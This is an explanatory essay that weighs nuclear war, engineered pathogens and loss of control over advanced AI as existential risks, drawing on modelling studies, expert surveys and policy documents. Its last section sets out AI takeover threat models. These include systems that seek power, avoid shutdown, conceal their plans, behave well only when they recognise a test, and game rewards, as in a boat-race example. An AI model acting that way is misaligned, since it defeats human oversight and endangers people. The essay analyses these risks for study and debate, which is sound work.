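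Soot high in the atmosphere spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground. Land cools within weeks and oceans more slowly, and rainfall declines because less water evaporates. In 2007 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues simulated the effect of 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. The Earth's average surface temperature fell by 7–8°C, compared with about 5°C at the depth of the last ice age. Much less cooling can ruin a harvest. One cold spell at the wrong time can stop rice from setting grain, and maize may not ripen in a shortened summer.

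In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled the famine that could follow a nuclear war. They put six amounts of soot, each from a different war, into a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could still feed two years after the war if international trade stopped. Five of the wars were between India and Pakistan, and the sixth was between the United States and Russia. The table shows the smallest and largest India-Pakistan wars and the US-Russia war. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

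| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons | Fall in calories from crops | Killed directly | Without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 7% on average over five years | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
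| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | About 90% in the third and fourth years | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The larger scenarios assume many weapons. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 400 warheads, and 4,400 is more than all countries have deployed today. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, considers it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. Half the Russian and American stockpiles would be about 4,000 warheads, but half the deployed warheads would be about 2,000, the number in the review's large-war scenario.

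Xia and colleagues also leave out ways people could adapt, such as planting hardier crops or producing food that needs little sunlight. But they also omit shortages of fuel and fertilizer, extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, and radioactive fallout. It isn't obvious which set of omissions matters more.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The main scientific dispute is over an earlier step, how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published a study of the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. Earlier studies had assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated a burning city district in detail and found that, of more than 3 million tonnes of soot from all the fires, only about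 0.2 million rose above 12 kilometres. The team concluded that significant global cooling from such a war was highly unlikely.

Robock's group responded in 2019 that Los Alamos had simulated a district resembling a suburb of Atlanta, with far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that strong winds had kept a firestorm from forming. The group also objected that the fire simulation ended after 40 minutes, when much of the fuel had yet to burn. Reisner and colleagues defended their result in a published reply.

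Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the disagreement over nuclear cooling to institutions. University scientists have mostly found severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which severe cooling would undermine because the smoke from a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests. Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that such a strike would be a form of suicide, and the physicist Edward Teller called him a propagandizer.

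Those interests are a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but they don't show which model is right. Robock's group also has political aims, as Ross acknowledges the early university researchers did. The results don't divide neatly by employer. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that intense fires in dense cities could reduce sunlight for about four years, while weaker fires would have little effect on the climate. Evidence from real fires has counted against the more alarming forecasts. In 1991 Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt farming across much of Asia, but the smoke didn't rise high enough.

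The National Academies committee reviewed the existing literature without running its own climate models or taking a side. Ross reports that this literature largely agrees that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling. Researchers disagree about whether the soot would get there. The committee found some of the largest uncertainties in the fires. Nobody has good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities, how rubble burns, or how much smoke the rain would remove. The other large uncertainties concern food systems and human behaviour. Because errors accumulate from one step to the next, the National Academies conclude that precise estimates of the outcome of any given war are not yet possible.

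The death toll from a larger war depends heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In the Los Alamos study, the amount was about 4% of what earlier researchers had assumed. If the same ratio held for a war between the United States and Russia, the soot would fall from 150 million tonnes to 6 million, close to the smallest scenario in the table. Roughly 255 million people would then lack food, in addition to 360 million killed directly. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would fall short of the 800 million deaths that define a global catastrophe. However, the Los Alamos study did not cover a war of this size, and larger fires should lift their smoke higher, so the true ratio could be much higher than 4%.

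### What experts expect by 2045

The case for putting nuclear war first depends on its probability as well as its severity. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, asked 110 experts on nuclear risk and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. If the risk is constant over 21 years, 5% corresponds to about 0.24% a year and 1% to about 0.05%.

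Both figures fit the historical record well, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Earlier surveys asked about different events, but they show that experts have often been more worried than these figures suggest. In 2005, 79 specialists in proliferation and security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this is weak evidence against the forecast, which implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

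The median participant thought that a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert put the chance of such a war at 5%. Experts considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan much more likely, at 25% by 2030, and thought it would roughly double the risk. They also put the chance of Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030 at 25%, and expected that to raise the risk by half. The median participant thought summits between adversaries would not change the risk, which is a reason not to expect the Shenzhen summit to reduce it much.

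The survey also supports the claim that people can reduce the danger. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk by 25%, reviews of safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use by 20%, and six such policies together by half. But experts gave only a 15% chance that governments would set up the network, or 25% if someone spent $500 million promoting it. These are opinions about policies that nobody has tried on this scale. The panel also included very few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would begin.

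### From billions of deaths to extinction

A war that kills 10 million people is far from one that kills everyone. The experts' 5% chance of such a war would imply a 1% chance of extinction by 2045 only if one in five such wars ended in extinction. Even the worst result in *Nature Food* leaves roughly 3 billion survivors, more than 99.9998% of whom would have to die for the population to fall below 5,000.

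Survivors would be spread unevenly. Most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and so are most of the large land masses, which cool faster than coasts and islands. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could still feed its people after even the largest war, mainly on wheat, and that New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. They expected both countries to receive many refugees. In a 2022 paper, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study how islands could survive such disasters, also picked out Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. All these places would lose imported fuel, medicines and spare parts, and some could become very poor. But they would still have tens of millions of people, with farms, schools and working governments, which is far more than humanity needs to avoid extinction.

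The philosopher Toby Ord reasons similarly in *The Precipice* (2020). He sees no clear reason why New Zealand or south-eastern Australia would not survive a nuclear war with most of their technology and institutions intact. His personal estimate is that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century.

One reason to put the figure higher is that civilization might not recover. The first industrial societies had coal and oil close to the surface, much of which is gone. Survivors would have some advantages over those societies, including refined metal in the ruins, libraries, and the knowledge that industrial machines are possible. A population of 3 billion growing by 1% a year would return to 8 billion in about a century. Past disasters offer limited reassurance. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a third and half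 of its people, but the plague left fields and the climate intact.

A better argument is that other shocks would follow the war. Starving states might use biological weapons, or survivors might live for generations under governments that care little about safety. On this view, nuclear war matters mainly because it would leave humanity less able to handle other dangers. The argument is plausible, but it makes the existential part of the case depend on those other dangers, and it is even harder to quantify than the soot.

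### What would change the ranking

Nuclear war has a strong claim to first place if the goal is to prevent as many deaths as possible in the next twenty years. The weapons already exist, the experts' 5% estimate is not small, and the death toll could reach billions. It ranks lower for someone who cares mainly about extinction, unless survivors are much more fragile than they appear to be.

New findings on soot would matter most to the first of these rankings. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027, and the National Academies want modelling groups to run the same scenarios and compare their results. If fires in dense modern cities sent most of their soot into the stratosphere, a large war would almost inevitably cause a global famine. If rain removed most of the soot, the death toll would depend mainly on how many cities were hit and whether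 trade continued.

Political events could change the ranking sooner. A war between Russia and NATO would immediately raise the annual risk of nuclear war, and giving AI a part in launch decisions might too. Reducing the Russian and American arsenals to a few hundred warheads each would make the 150-million-tonne scenario practically impossible, and taking missiles off high alert would give an officer in Petrov's position hours instead of minutes.

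## The case for putting engineered pathogens first

People who put engineered pathogens first fear them more than bombs mainly because pathogens can spread. A nuclear warhead destroys one area once, while people infected with a contagious virus carry it to others. If every case infects two more people, the twentieth round of infection produces about a million new cases. Those who hold this view add that an attacker would need no arsenal, that laboratories have already released dangerous agents by accident, and that the tools for altering organisms keep getting cheaper.

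Martin Rees, an astronomer who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the case in the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). He thinks an engineered pandemic could be at least as devastating as COVID-19 and that both its probability and potential severity are rising. He notes that gene sequencing became a million times cheaper in 20 years, though sequencing only reads DNA and the cost of writing it has fallen much less. In 2017 Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. Whether he won depends on the origin of COVID-19, which is still unsettled.

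In an interview that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Exaggerating the risks*, Toby Ord said that wider access to biotechnology could make the pool of people who might misuse it "thousands or millions of times larger". A larger pool is more likely to include someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe. If one person in a million wants this, the expected number is 0.01 among 10,000 people with the necessary skills and 10 among 10 million. This calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, and it leaves out how often they would fail.

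### What natural pandemics have done

When the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, the continent had perhaps 80 million of the world's roughly 400 million people. The plague killed a third to half of Europeans in about five years, or about 7–10% of humanity. With deaths in the Middle East and North Africa included, it may be the only pandemic on record that passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The 1918 influenza killed at most 5% of humanity. For the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO estimated 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population.

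Plague would do far less harm today because antibiotics cure it if treatment starts early. But past pandemics don't set an upper limit on how deadly an engineered pathogen could be. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and the number of hosts they kill is largely a side effect. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might look for combinations of traits that evolution does not favour. Scientists disagree about whether such combinations are biologically possible.

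### Accidents, state programmes and attacks

The 1972 convention that bans biological weapons has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, on diseases that included smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant and killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped the victims and found that the cases formed a line downwind of the plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts.

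Terrorists have had much less success with biological weapons than states have. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody. Its anthrax was a harmless strain that vaccine makers use. The sect did kill people with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, including 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

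The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five. According to the Hindustan Times article, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters. He killed himself before he could stand trial. A National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an insider with legitimate access and years of training carried out a deadly biological attack, which a rich sect had failed to do.

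Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so neither attack could have started an epidemic. Broad and Metz write that a gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life. They cite no source for this, and the distribution would be the hard part, since an attacker would have to deliver a dose to every person on Earth.

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so virologists think it had been kept in a freezer since then. It may have escaped from a laboratory or, perhaps more likely, from a vaccine trial that went wrong. Most people over 25 had some immunity and the illness was usually mild, yet by a common estimate it killed about 700,000 people.

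In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker became the last person to die of the disease. She was a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. Investigators never established how the virus reached her. Health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, and the only other person to catch the disease was her mother, who survived. The outbreak shows that a respected laboratory can fail to contain a virus, and that a vaccine and a quick response can limit an outbreak to two cases.

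Each condition for the feared disaster has therefore occurred, but never all of them together. Accidents have released contagious agents. States have had the skill to make terrible weapons but strong reasons not to use them. Aum wanted mass death but lacked competence. The case for putting pathogens first depends on how likely a single group or laboratory accident is to combine these conditions.

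Broad and Metz point out that fear of retaliation restrains states. A contagious weapon could also infect the attacker's own population. But retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, and it took more than a decade to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk. The threat of retaliation also does nothing to prevent accidents or deter someone who is willing to die.

### The ferret experiments and the rules on dangerous research

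In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza affects much as it affects people. Wild H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, usually to learn what changes might arise naturally.

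An American advisory board asked both teams to leave the key details out of their papers, and leading influenza researchers agreed to pause the work. The board then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Defenders said the experiments proved that bird flu could adapt to mammals and identified mutations for health agencies to look for. Critics replied that few countries test enough birds and other animals to use that information, and that safer experiments could answer most of the same questions. The virus was also less dangerous than early headlines implied, since none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's version through the air died.

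Much of the dispute was about how likely an accident was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory doing such work for one year had a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier reduced the probability for each of his own laboratory's precautions, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets. His figures implied a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

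Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average, but his risk estimate is so low that it is hard to believe. It is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and one careless or dishonest worker can defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates imply a 1–10% chance that ten laboratories working for ten years would cause a pandemic. Even 1% is a large risk to take for a list of mutations.

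The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with extra review. It has now banned the most dangerous part. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Federal money may not support research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing any of these outcomes if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body must review borderline projects. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

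In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya calls the new U.S. policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are so broad that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

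SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Their concern is reasonable. Virologists routinely adapt human viruses to infect mice to test treatments, which changes the viruses' host range, and whether the ban applies depends on someone's guess about the consequences. The older rules relied more on lists of named pathogens, which were clearer but missed anything unlisted.

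The ban also does not bind laboratories that take no federal funds. According to the U.S. Government policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a security concern. Agencies planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026.

### Screening orders for DNA

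In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to that experiment. Companies that sell synthetic DNA began to compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. Leading suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening procedure in 2009, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

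But a supplier could ignore all this. Jason Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly and that a company that skips it may win the order. Careful firms therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a public-spirited one, to want binding rules.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that partly addresses this risk. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must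 run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to every supplier in the American market, and GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) called for such a law in June. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that screening does not address other ways of altering organisms, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

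The market is also international. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, but Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries are under no explicit requirement to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Large exporters would probably adopt them sooner this way than through a treaty, but companies with only local customers would have no reason to change.

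### Gene editing, gene drives and mirror life

Public debate often puts all of engineered biology together, but its branches differ greatly in how far they could spread.

| Branch | When it could do harm | How the change spreads | Furthest plausible reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable human gene editing | Now | From parent to child | Edited people and their descendants |
| Gene drives | Within years | By mating within a species | A wild species and those that depend on it |
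| Altered pathogens | Now | By infection | Worldwide; experts dispute extinction |
| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps 10 to 30 years | By growth in hosts, soil and water | Worldwide, including crops and wildlife |

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing an embryo can make unintended changes that the child's descendants inherit, and it might deepen inequality if only rich parents could buy improvements. These are serious ethical and medical problems, but they have no clear route to extinction. Edits are not contagious, so they would threaten the species only if nearly all parents chose ones with the same hidden defect. Even then, doctors would have decades to notice the defect.

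Gene drives spread faster than ordinary genes. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself during reproduction, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. In the ideal case, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared in each generation. A share that starts at 99% falls to 98%, 96% and 92% over the first three generations, and is below 1% after nine. Mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year, but people would need more than two centuries.

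Gene drives threaten ecosystems much more than they threaten people directly. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so the potential benefit is large. But a drive could also spread into countries that have not approved it or into related species, and it would be hard to recall. A draft NIH biosafety policy (2026) would extend the agency's rules from engineered DNA to all biohazards, and in it NIH promises guidance on gene drive research.

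Mirror life could reach much further than gene drives. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. The biologists who called for a halt in 2024 made their case that December in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards mirror life. Two of the 38 write in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that such an organism could exist within 10 to 30 years.

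They reason that a mirror bacterium might grow almost unopposed in the body. The immune system recognizes invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and to mount a full response to a bacterium, the body must also cut up its proteins with enzymes that fit only the natural form. A mirror bacterium would not need any special ability to cause disease, just as ordinary microbes can kill people whose immune systems have failed. Animals and plants could be vulnerable for similar reasons. In soil and water, the viruses and small predators that limit bacterial populations might be unable to infect or digest it, and it could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

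If all this is right, mirror bacteria would escape some of the limits on ordinary epidemics. They could persist without human hosts, so quarantine would not stop them, and they might destroy harvests as well as people. Each step is plausible, but nobody can test the whole argument without making mirror bacteria, which would be dangerous if the argument is correct. They might also grow too slowly to do much damage, because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness.

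Some researchers think restrictions could come too soon. Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still far out of reach and that work on the molecules has medical uses. Mirror-image drugs, for instance, could last longer in the body because enzymes can't break them down. Adamala and her colleagues would allow work on mirror molecules to continue. The two sides disagree about which steps toward a mirror cell come too close to creating one, and the answer may change as techniques improve.

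*Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) reports that several authors helped to plan meetings on the subject for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore. The clearest change in the rules so far is a footnote in the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which counts the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal money may not support. A ban does little harm while the technology is at least a decade away and few people's careers depend on it, which is a good argument for acting now on a long-run hazard.

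### Could a disease kill everyone?

Many sceptics accept that engineered pathogens could kill millions of people but doubt that they could cause extinction. For her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. She found that much of their knowledge was tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down in full. Soviet plants had trouble reproducing one another's work even with written procedures, and needed experienced staff on site. Cheap equipment and published papers therefore help a beginner less than they seem to, and Aum's failures fit this account.

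The usual reply is that skills become easier as companies turn them into kits, services and automated machines, and AI may supply some of the guidance that novices lack. The need for tacit knowledge also does not stop people who already have it. It is a strong reason to expect few successful attacks by amateurs, but a much weaker reason to feel safe from states, insiders or accidents.

Biology also limits the danger. A disease that kills quickly tends to spread less, because people who fall gravely ill soon after infection meet few others. There are exceptions. Smallpox killed about 30% of its victims and spread well for centuries, and people with HIV can infect others for years before they fall ill. A designer might also start with a combination of traits that evolution would not favour, but evolution would continue after release. The myxoma virus, which Australia introduced in 1950 to control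 rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become dominant and the rabbits were becoming resistant. Australia still has a large rabbit population.

A standard model of epidemics shows how difficult it would be to kill everyone. Let R be the average number of people that each case infects when nobody is immune, and z the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. If people mix at random and take no precautions,

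z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where e is about 2.718. In a world of 8 billion people, the number of survivors would be roughly as follows.

| R | Share infected | Survivors if half of the infected die | Survivors if 99% of the infected die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.8 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4 billion | 135 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4 billion | 80 million |

The 1918 influenza had an R of about 2, and smallpox had one closer to 5. No known disease that spreads easily through the air kills close to 99% of the people it infects. Even the worst result leaves 80 million survivors, thousands of times more than the 5,000 that the forecasting tournament used as its threshold for extinction. Unlike the survivors of a nuclear winter, they would have intact fields, buildings and machines, though perhaps too few people who knew how to run them.

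Real people would also take precautions. In 1918 American Samoa closed its harbour and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. Remote islands, Antarctic stations and isolated peoples would make it very hard for any disease to reach everyone. But people need a warning to isolate themselves, and HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it in 1981. Islands also reopen eventually, and a pathogen that survived in animals or soil could then infect the people who had been isolated.

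Extinctions of wild species give some support to both sides. A 2006 review by Katherine Smith and colleagues found that infectious disease had contributed to less than 4% of about 830 extinctions recorded since 1500. But scientists blame a single fungal disease for the probable loss of about 90 amphibian species. The fungus infects hundreds of species, so common frogs can carry it to a rare species even when few of the rare frogs are left. This is a reason to worry more about organisms that can infect many species, as mirror bacteria might, than about a virus that infects only people.

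The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that estimates of extinction risk from biology are greatly exaggerated. He disputes, among others, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century. Broad and Metz cite that estimate as a sign that scientists consider the threat low, but it is more than 30 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Thorstad argues that the usual evidence, such as past plagues, Soviet weapons and laboratory leaks, supports concern about terrible outbreaks but doesn't show how any of them would end humanity. That criticism seems right. His claim that most experts are sceptical is weaker, because it relies on a few groups of researchers.

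Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects that people often ignore every other danger when they calculate the value of reducing such a risk. Suppose that biology carries a 1% risk of extinction per century and nothing else threatens humanity. People can expect to survive about 99 more centuries, and cutting the biological risk by a hundredth of its size in every century adds roughly one more. Now suppose that other dangers add 15% per century. The same cut adds only about five months, because something else would probably cause extinction soon anyway.

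This counts against arguments for biosecurity that depend on a very long future. It matters much less to someone who wants to protect people alive today, because the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic are reason enough to spend money on vaccines and safer laboratories.

When Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz in September 2026 that an escaped virus worries him more than an escaped AI, he was comparing deaths on a scale smaller than extinction. The 1977 influenza supports his view, since it probably killed hundreds of thousands of people after decades in a freezer. Extinction is different partly because a virus can't seek out people on a remote island, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system acting against humanity might.

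## The case for putting loss of control over advanced AI first

People who put loss of control first argue that advanced AI is the only one of the three technologies that could actively resist containment. An AI system that makes plans could prepare for countermeasures and hide what it was doing. Nobody has built a system that could defeat humanity this way, so the case is an argument about future systems, supported by what researchers have seen in present ones.

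### The argument in six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
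|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand what power would bring them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
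| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for the total it produces. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain gets about 10%. Doubling the third premise as well raises that to 20%, while keeping the third at its original value and cutting the fifth to 5% lowers it to about 1%. Most of the dispute is therefore about how hard these systems are to control and whether people could correct a failure before it spread. Splitting an argument into many steps can make the total too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain.

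The systems in the first premise outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. Companies have reason to build them, since a system that can pursue a goal for weeks is worth more than one that only answers questions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China could push both towards weaker safety rules, though they don't think China is committed to racing yet.

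The third premise comes from the way developers train AI. They reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing a goal into the program, and training strengthens whatever produced the score. In a well-known case, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Anyone watching could see that mistake. A system that behaved well only because it recognized a test would be much harder to notice, since it would get the same score as one that shared its makers' aims.

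Power helps with almost any goal. A system with a long-term task can do more with money, computing capacity and access to other machines, and it can't finish the task if someone switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown even if nobody had trained it to do either. This reasoning is weaker for systems with short, limited tasks, such as translating one letter.

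Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more certain than Carlsmith. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that present methods would give a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at nearly everything) goals that nobody chose. It would then use the world's resources for those goals and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. They also think there would be no second try, because nobody could learn from an accident that left humanity dead or powerless, as engineers learned from aircraft and reactor accidents.

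Carlsmith leaves more room for correction, because weaker systems may fail first and people could learn from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons would carry over, because a system that cannot defeat its makers is in a different position from one that can. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. How much carries over depends on how quickly the systems improve and how well people understand them, and nobody knows either.

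### A danger that can plan

Carlsmith contrasts loss of control with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". A pathogen adapts, but through random mutation and selection, with no foresight. New Zealand might escape the worst of a nuclear winter because of its location, and an island might escape a plague by closing its harbour. Neither location nor a closed harbour would give much protection against an AI opponent that knew about these refuges and could reach them.

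Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggests in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that such a system could use robots to make new pathogens or trick people into a nuclear war. He compares asking people how it would kill them to asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out. The comparison explains why no one can list every method, but it also makes it possible to argue for the danger without giving details. Carlsmith himself calls the usual comparison between humans and chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. People also train and test the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no part in shaping humans.

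An AI system that killed everyone this year would soon stop working, because it runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and replacement parts from factories with human workers. It would first need robots able to run the mines, factories and power stations, or it would have to leave alive enough people willing to run them. This makes sudden extinction harder to bring about than permanent disempowerment, which could leave the workforce in place. A system might wait until it no longer needed people, but waiting would give them more time to discover what it was planning.

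### Who holds this view

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Stuart Russell, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

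The statement places AI beside the other two dangers, not above them, though people often cite it as support for putting AI first. It also doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who worried only about terrorists using AI could have signed it. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord does rank AI above the other two. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, three times his figure for engineered pandemics and 100 times his figure for nuclear war.

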